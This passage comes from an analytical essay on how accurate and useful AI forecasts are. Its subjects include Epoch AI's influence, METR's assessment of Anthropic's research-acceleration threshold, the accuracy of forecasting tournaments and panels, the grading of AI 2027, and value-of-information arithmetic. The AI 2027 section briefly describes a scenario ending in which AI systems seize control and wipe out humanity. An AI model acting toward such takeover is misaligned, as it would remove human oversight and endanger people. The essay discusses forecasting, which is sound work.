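Vivalt already had an example from economics in which forecasts change a decision almost mechanically. Before running an experiment, researchers have to decide how many people to include, based on how large an effect they expect. If forecasts suggest that the effect will be half as large as they had assumed, they need about four times as many participants to detect it equally reliably. Vivalt says she would now never run an experiment without using forecasts for this calculation. Few decisions about AI have a formula that uses a forecast, though a rule that takes effect at a stated threshold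 comes close.

### Epoch AI's record

Epoch AI, a trend research group, publishes more about its influence than most forecasters do. Its *2025 impact report* (2026) counts 107 notable mentions in the media and in reports, and says this is double the previous year's figure. But its *2024 Impact Report* claimed more than 200, which at face value would mean that mentions fell by half. Epoch AI presumably tightened its definition of a notable mention and recounted the earlier year. The other figures are consistent, and website users rose from 229,000 to 987,000.

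Epoch AI has plenty of access to decision-makers. In 2025 it briefed members of the US Congress and British officials, and it completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations for clients including the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater. It lists further technical consultations for the EU AI Office in 2026. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, also coauthored *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre on using the computing power that goes into a model to decide which rules apply to it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contained such a threshold, so the report could help officials apply or revise it but can't have been the reason they chose one.

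A few testimonials in the 2025 report come closer to describing actual decisions. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, writes that AI timelines are a key uncertainty in the foundation's AI strategy. His team often took inputs from Epoch AI's reports when it updated its analysis of timelines. Epoch AI's data could plausibly have influenced grants worth many millions of dollars, although Muehlhauser does not name a grant that the data changed.

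Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, says the company assesses its internal models using a method from a paper it wrote with Epoch AI. The method puts models that were given different tests on a common scale, and Shah says it supports many kinds of decisions. He was less sure whether the company would use an extension of the method that forecasts dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had also commissioned the paper, so it already wanted something like this before the work began.

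Epoch AI asked people it regularly talks to for these statements and published a selection. The statements show that its work can be useful, but not how many people received it without changing their decisions.

### Anthropic's threshold and METR's assessment

The best-documented recent case is Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the progress it expected. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the test in the company's current policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, so a forecast can satisfy this condition. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

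METR had been questioning Anthropic's judgement on the subject for months. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size, wording and framing.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that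 the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

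The assessment relied heavily on an index that Anthropic had adapted from one of Epoch AI's. Epoch AI launched the original in October 2025 to combine many benchmark results into a single score. On Anthropic's version, METR found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The threshold is two, so the choice of index and method could determine whether a company appears to have crossed it. The people who design such measures may therefore have more influence on safety decisions than those who publish another estimate of when AGI will arrive. However, Anthropic might have built a similar index without Epoch AI's example.

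The news spread quickly. The Associated Press story that ran as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared the same day. A few days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had moved many people towards shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

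It is harder to say whether METR changed Anthropic's decision. Earlier in the week that METR published, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic made its announcement four days later. The timing suggests outside pressure may have helped. But METR had been inside the company since August, and Anthropic had its own data throughout, so Anthropic could have reached the same view alone.

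Even if METR did change Anthropic's mind, declaring that a threshold has been met reduces risk only if the company then acts differently. Zinner asks what the declaration changes about how Anthropic develops AI. If it led Anthropic to delay a training run or adopt a stricter safeguard, that would be much stronger evidence that the assessment mattered.

### Whether AI timelines redirected the movement

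The boldest claim for forecasting's influence is that it has changed what effective altruists fund and work on. When Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting programme in 2024, one commenter guessed that research on AI timelines had redirected more altruistic money in recent years than any other research. Rosenberg makes a similar point about careers, noting that 80,000 Hours uses timelines in its advice.

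There is some public support for this. 80,000 Hours turned its focus to AI in 2025 partly because of AI timelines, and Muehlhauser's statement shows that the largest funder in the field also pays attention to them. These organisations control a lot of money and influence many careers, so a forecast that shifted their timelines by a few years could matter more than many newspaper citations.

It is hard to tell whether forecasts changed people's decisions, because people could also see AI improving for themselves. Many who changed their plans after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have done so without reading a forecast. Earlier decisions are more informative. 80,000 Hours first ranked risks from AI as its top problem in 2016, when there was no capable chatbot to try, so it must have been acting on arguments about the future. But those arguments were about how dangerous advanced AI could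 be as well as when it would arrive, and nobody has separated the two effects.

The work that people credit with this influence also looks different from the forecasting Abramovitch attacks. A forecaster at the Swift Centre asked him why *AI 2027* and Cotra's research on timelines did not count as successes. Elsewhere, Abramovitch said he was mostly criticising judgmental forecasting in Tetlock's style. He had doubts about *AI 2027* too, and expected its more aggressive predictions to make AI safety advocates look foolish. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that crowd forecasting's record so far was not great. He was more excited about work that takes deep thought and introduces new ways of seeing a problem, and said he had changed what he worked on for that reason.

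A forecast that redirects a whole movement can do harm on the same scale if it is wrong. If transformative AI is further off than the movement's funders think, they may have neglected slower projects that would have had time to succeed. The value of AI timelines therefore depends on how accurate they are, as well as on how much money they have redirected.

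## Checking whether AI forecasts are accurate enough to use

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics, and nobody can yet score their forecasts of when AI will transform the world. But a forecast can be useful without being very accurate, as long as it is more accurate than what the decision-maker would otherwise rely on, such as a hunch, an AI company's announcement or an extrapolation from last year's figures.

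### Forecasts made three years ahead

The best test of forecasts made several years in advance is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI's staff ran from June to October 2022. FRI's accuracy analysis covers 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of discussion and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

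By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and FRI published an analysis that September. Four of the answers concerned AI milestones. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

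| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are read as the chance of at least that much progress, a well-calibrated group should be above 50 percent about as often as below it. The superforecasters were at about 20 percent or lower all four times. If the questions were unrelated, a calibrated group would do this about once in 600 tries (0.2⁴). But they were closely related, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the four misses may have come from one large mistake.

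Superforecasters and experts both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

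Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored around the tournament's 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

Individual forecasters, however, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Even the combined forecasts did not beat the trend rule. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. A policymaker with a good data series should therefore ask what a forecaster adds to it. Many policy questions have no such series, and for those it is fairer to compare forecasters with the educated public.

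### Forecasts made one year ahead

Shorter forecasts have done better, at least on test scores. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI's progress in 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

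| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
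| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave just a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

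People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. This counts against Eli Lifland's idea of settling disputes about AI timelines with questions about the next year or two. Some people with long timelines expect test scores to rise just as fast, but think the scores are weaker evidence of whether AI can do real work. Someone still has to find a near-term question about work itself to separate the two groups.

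Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a more varied set of predictions, which its author made in January. In each of five areas, the author named a task that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. By mid-August, AI systems had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and had probably made a simple story-based video game. They had also arguably met the harder mathematics target, research good enough for a top journal, but were far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

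The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. The stated probabilities may still prove accurate, since they imply that AI would do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the August tally was close to that. Ten predictions are too few to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from a slightly cautious one.

FRI's main source of new evidence is a standing panel, which it first surveyed in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and participants explain their reasoning in writing. The panel is meant to replace bold claims about AI with forecasts that can be proved wrong. Some of its forecasts have already turned out to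 be wrong.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still far too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

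A second miss involved METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, experts predicted that the longest horizon at 80 percent success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

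The panel's most striking forecast was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027. The optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had talked of solving one within about a year and a half. The pessimists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

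Some panellists gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years before any award, so their numbers were partly forecasts of how FRI would judge the question. A reader who took the 10 percent as a guide to AI's mathematical ability would still have been misled.

Metaculus users also expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much later than it came. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they expected one in the 2040s when forecasting in July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Traders then raised the odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. The odds rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the old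 odds were too low and the new ones an overreaction. A decision-maker who checked that market twice in November would have seen two very different forecasts, and perhaps neither was good.

### Forecasts of AGI

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked its panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's central estimate was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median superforecaster's central estimate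 was 2047.

People who quote "2050" often leave out the assumption behind it. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so these experts think AGI becomes more likely than not several years after that.

The panel's forecasts have been moving towards faster change. Nine months earlier, FRI had asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, where level 8 includes electricity and level 9 agriculture. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups answered before AI's mathematical results in the autumn, so the June figures are already somewhat old.

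Forecasts on long-run questions are also easy to misreport. Because nobody can check a forecast about 2030 today, FRI asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that progress had been "rapid". It then described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that these are different quantities. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20 percent, even though they think rapid progress has no chance of happening. FRI corrected the wording, but the error shows how much of the skill in this work lies in writing and reporting the question.

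### AI 2027

The most detailed public forecast of AI is *AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they are automating much of the company's coding, and in mid-2026 China merges its AI projects to catch up. Early in 2027, AI takes over coding entirely. After October 2027, before any AI is superintelligent, the scenario splits in two. In the "race" ending, the AI systems take control and wipe out humanity, while the "slowdown" ending is more hopeful.

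Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had made a similar attempt in 2021, when language models could barely add single digits, in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls the post "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander coauthored the new scenario and is not a neutral judge, but OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. Kokotajlo and Alexander presented *AI 2027* on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and the scenario drew enough press coverage that the authors later had to correct reports about their dates.

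FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to reach superhuman coding as the other forecasters expected.

People can grade a concrete scenario against what happens. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how far each measure has moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move. A figure of 100 percent means that progress matches the predicted pace, and 50 percent means that it is half as fast. The paper puts the overall pace in 2025 at about 65 percent.

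The individual results varied widely. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real score had risen only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. OpenBrain led by three to nine months in the story, but the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

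*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside review, was more favorable. It noted that a model had scored 82 percent on the coding test by the end of September, and called the forecast remarkably close. It also listed an August model's score as 80 percent, while the forecast's authors count it as 74.5. Even on the reviewer's figures, progress was a month or more behind the scenario, which is a large proportional error for a forecast made only four months ahead.

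In August 2026, the authors graded their predictions again and raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the early-2026 section on coding automation was very accurate, while the section on China was more of a miss because China did not appear to have merged its projects. The authors had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of their worst misses, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change of method.

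Their dates have moved in both directions. When the scenario came out, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, although their medians were later. A forecaster's median can fall after the most likely year if they give some probability to much later dates. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it earlier, to mid-2028. Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that at some point in 2027 a leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

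Marcus Abramovitch and Toby Ord both expected missed dates to damage the field's credibility. The AI 2027 team has tried to limit that damage. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, and in January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, they published a correction stressing that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

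The project's revisions to its dates are defensible. Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should already have made it, so a good forecaster's dates should move unpredictably. The title is harder to defend, because it tied the project to one year when its authors thought a later date more likely than not, and few readers will look up the difference between the single most likely year and the median.

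Recent events have made a 2027 forecast look less rash than it did in February, but they have also made being wrong more damaging, because the authors now predict that date too. Their new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If governments or companies do, perhaps partly because of warnings like this one, the forecast will go untested, and many people will still count it as a failure.

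### When a trend breaks

Trend researchers can point to their data when someone questions a forecast, but they have to assume that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it. In the autumn of 2026, several trends in AI appeared to break at once.

In September, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its capabilities index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI found that this was above the trend. METR estimated that the annual gain on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen from about 15 points to about 29, according to a chart from METR's assessment reproduced in the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026).

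METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a larger break in figures that OpenAI had published. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own computer code, so lower is better. Since early 2026 the loss had fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual formulas relating loss to computing power would suggest a slowdown.

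A break in the trend harms forecasts of dates most. Suppose a dangerous capability is likely to appear when the index has risen another 42 points. At 14 points a year that takes three years, and at 28 points it takes 18 months. An official who had planned a three-year programme of safeguards would be only halfway through it when the capability appeared. The error is worse for quantities that grow exponentially. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, it grows sixteenfold in a year rather than fourfold.

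Forecasters also can't be sure right away that a trend has broken. They will notice a change slowly if they fit a line to the last five years of data, but will mistake many flukes for changes if they use only the last six months. METR's estimate of the speed-up on Anthropic's index had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Knowing what caused a burst of AI progress helps forecasters judge whether it will last. A burst that came from one unusually large training run may not be repeated, but one that comes from AI doing more of the research could continue or accelerate. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up. The evidence is among the material Anthropic withheld, so other forecasters cannot check this conclusion.

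The simplest model from the *AI 2027* team shows how much a trend forecast can depend on its inputs. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for that point is May 2028.

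The least certain input is how much AI helps today. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4. With the other inputs unchanged, the forecast date is May 2029 if uplift starts at 1.2 and September 2027 if it starts at 4. Measuring uplift better would narrow that gap more than getting another opinion about the date.

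### Whose forecasts to use

Forecasters improve when they quickly find out they were wrong, which long-range questions rarely allow. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, some with deadlines more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Someone who started forecasting AI at 25 might see only a handful of ten-year predictions resolve before retiring.

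One way round this would be to trust the long-range views of people with good short-range records. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this idea with its tournament and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. FRI can test the link over a longer period in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions will be settled. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

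A forecaster who commented on Open Philanthropy's new programme in 2024 thought generalists might do worse than domain experts as questions became more specialised. Generalists do well by asking how often similar events have happened and adjusting carefully as news comes in. This helps less with questions such as whether a new training method will work on longer tasks, where few past cases are relevant and most of the evidence is technical.

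The tournament gives this some support. Experts assigned more than twice as much probability as superforecasters to the AI milestones that happened, though even the experts' probabilities were too low, and the two groups were equally accurate across all subjects. On FRI's newer panel, the groups usually give similar answers. When they disagreed in late 2025, experts tended to expect more progress. By the following spring, superforecasters had the earlier median date for AGI, and they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. So generalists can catch up on a technical subject, at least when they read the experts' arguments. They also have new competition from AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters' lead over the best of these systems was no longer statistically significant.

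A group of forecasters that is wrong in a consistent direction can still be useful. If events it gives a 10 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, a reader can treat its "10 percent" as 30. This works only if the record is long enough to measure the bias and the bias stays the same. Neither condition holds very well for AI. The record consists mostly of a few dozen related questions, and the superforecasters who were cautious in 2022 have since changed their views. A reader who still doubles or triples the superforecasters' probabilities might be correcting for a bias that is no longer there.

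But even a rough idea of a group's leanings helps in interpreting its forecasts. AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, and the companies' revenue was still nearly twice the respondents' median forecast. That is stronger evidence of surprising growth than if a group of sceptics had made the same error.

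## Estimating what one more forecaster adds

To estimate what they would add to a forecasting team, a newcomer has to ask how much the team's forecast would improve a decision, how likely the decision-maker is to use it, and how much worse the forecast would be without them. The value of an accurate forecast can range from a great deal to nothing depending on who receives it, and the newcomer deserves only part of the credit for that value.

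### What a forecast is worth to a funder

The value of information can be written as a formula:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after seeing the forecast − expected value of the best choice without it

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A, a rush to apply existing safety techniques, is worth 10 units of good if transformative AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. Project B, a training programme for new researchers, is worth 3 units if AI comes early and 9 if it comes late. The funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will come early. On average, A is worth 6.4 units (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4) and B is worth 6.6 (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9), so the funder chooses B.

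Now suppose the funder can first see a forecast of "early" or "late" that is right 70 percent of the time, whether AI comes early or late. The forecast will be correctly "early" in 28 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.7) and wrongly "early" in 18 percent (0.6 × 0.3), for a total of 46 percent. An "early" forecast raises the chance of early arrival from 40 percent to 28/46, or about 61 percent, and a "late" forecast lowers it to 12/54, or about 22 percent.

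| Forecast | How often the funder sees it | Chance of early arrival | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 46% | 61% | 7.65 | 5.35 |
| Late | 54% | 22% | 5.33 | 7.67 |

The funder chooses A after an "early" forecast and B after a "late" one, and can expect 7.66 units overall, 1.06 more than without the forecast. A perfect forecast would add 2.8 units, so a forecast that is wrong three times in ten still provides more than a third of the possible benefit.

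The forecast is worth nothing, however, to a funder who starts at 10 percent. B beats A by 8.4 units to 4.6, and an "early" forecast raises the chance of early arrival only to about 21 percent, below the 42 percent above which A becomes the better choice. The forecast would have to be right about 87 percent of the time before it could change this funder's decision. At 70 percent accuracy, it can help only funders who start between 23 and 62 percent.

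### From the forecast to the forecaster

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the first funder will listen to the forecast, and that one extra person is responsible for 10 percent of its value. That person then adds about 0.02 units:

1.06 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02

If a unit is worth $1 million, this comes to about $21,000, which is much less than it costs to employ a researcher. But other funders may face similar choices, and they can use the same forecast at almost no extra cost. With 50 such funders, not counting any who have already made up their minds, the extra person would add about $1 million.

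Since the factors multiply, doubling any of them doubles the answer, and the inputs that matter most are the ones that could be wrong by a large factor. The funder's starting estimate can reduce the value to zero. Accuracy also matters a lot, since a forecast that was right 60 percent of the time would be worth 0.48 units to the first funder, less than half as much as one that was right 70 percent of the time.

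Researchers can measure accuracy, at least on questions that resolve soon. Nobody has measured how often funders or officials act on AI forecasts, so the 20 percent is only an illustration. The economist Eva Vivalt's planned trial would help, though it concerns her own field. Nobody has measured the extra person's share either. In this example, a 10 percent share means that the forecast would be right roughly 68 percent of the time without the extra person, instead of 70 percent. Most applicants for a forecasting job would struggle to show that they could improve an established team by that much.

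### Why another opinion adds little

In the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Vivalt writes that five forecasts provide much of the benefit of averaging, and ten provide more. In her data, averaging reduced the squared error by about 60 percent. Small adjustments to the forecasts then removed about 60 percent of the error that remained.

In a simple model, part of each person's error is individual and tends to cancel out in an average, and the rest is shared by everyone. If 60 percent of the squared error is individual and one person's squared error is set at 100, the average forecast of *n* people has a squared error of 40 + 60/*n*. That is 52 for five people, 46 for ten and 45.5 for eleven, so a newcomer who joins a group of ten removes about half a point. Someone who discovers the adjustments Vivalt describes could reduce a large crowd's squared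 error from about 40 to 16.

Vivalt's data come from people forecasting the results of social science studies, many of whom know the subject well. Another commenter doubted that detailed technical questions on a general forecasting site would benefit as much from a crowd. The error that forecasters share may also be larger for AI. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament gave AI milestones low probabilities, and adding more people with the same outlook would not have corrected them. A newcomer would have helped more by finding evidence that the whole group's probabilities were too low.

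### Choosing questions worth answering

A forecaster can also add value by working on better questions. In *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, Sempere (2021) rated a random sample of 200 questions for their relevance to decisions, their fit with forecasters' skills and the scope of their subject. Many scored poorly. Some were too narrow to affect any decision, such as the winning time in the women's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others, such as whether Israel would recognise Palestine by 2070, concerned events so large that Sempere thought nobody reading the forecast could influence them.

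Ten questions shared the top score. Sempere supposed that good forecasts on each were worth about $2,000 a year, scaled the total up to the 1,818 questions on the site with more than ten predictions, and assumed that the best questions provided 80 percent of the value:

$2,000 × 10 × (1,818 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.8 ≈ $225,000 a year

The $2,000 is a guess made for the sake of argument, and the total rises or falls with it. Sempere also thought the site might do good in other ways, for example by being ready for an emergency like the COVID pandemic. But if most of the value lies in one question out of twenty, someone who forecasts whatever is on the site will spend most of their time on questions that hardly matter.

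Knowing in advance which questions will be informative is hard. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could do it. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight models to propose a smaller question for each, one that would be settled within a 30-day window and whose answer should shift the odds. They then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the smaller question was settled with its average in the 24 hours after. Even the strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline based on random timing. Companies have released more capable models since.

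Dai and colleagues define the value of information as the expected fall in uncertainty about the larger question. They measure uncertainty in bits, using entropy, which is 1 at a probability of 50 percent and 0 at certainty:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

value of information = H(*p*) − [*q* × H(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) × H(*p*₀)]

Here *p* is the probability before the smaller question is settled, *q* is the chance that its answer is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities after a yes and a no. By this measure, the 70 percent forecast is worth 0.11 bits to the funder who starts at 40 percent and 0.04 bits to the one who starts at 10 percent. The second funder learns something but has no reason to act differently.

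People can find more informative questions by asking experts what would change their minds. FRI researchers wrote 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They asked eight superforecasters how much the answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Eight people is a small panel, and nobody can check their estimates for 2100. But if the true advantage is even a third as large, a good interviewer adds much more than another person answering the existing questions.

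### Whether solving beats predicting

Even a forecaster who adds something might have done more good by working directly on safety or policy. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum argued this in 2022 in response to a prize from the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely AGI was to lead to catastrophe if developed by 2070.

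The author mainly argued that solving a problem does more good than predicting it. Someone could forecast everything about AGI with perfect calibration and leave it as dangerous as before. A cheap, working method of keeping advanced AI under control would make catastrophe less likely and also change the fund's estimate of the risk. The author thought that people who try to solve a problem learn a good deal about how hard it is, whereas forecasters produce less that helps solve it. A large prize might also tempt researchers away from work they had good reason to think was more important.

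The author appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time spent on that part. If a safety team spends a tenth of its time deciding what to work on, making those decisions instant would speed up the team by at most 11 percent (1 ÷ 0.9). The analogy is limited because it considers only speed. A good forecast can also improve the team's choice of project, and a team that chooses the wrong one may waste the other nine-tenths of its time.

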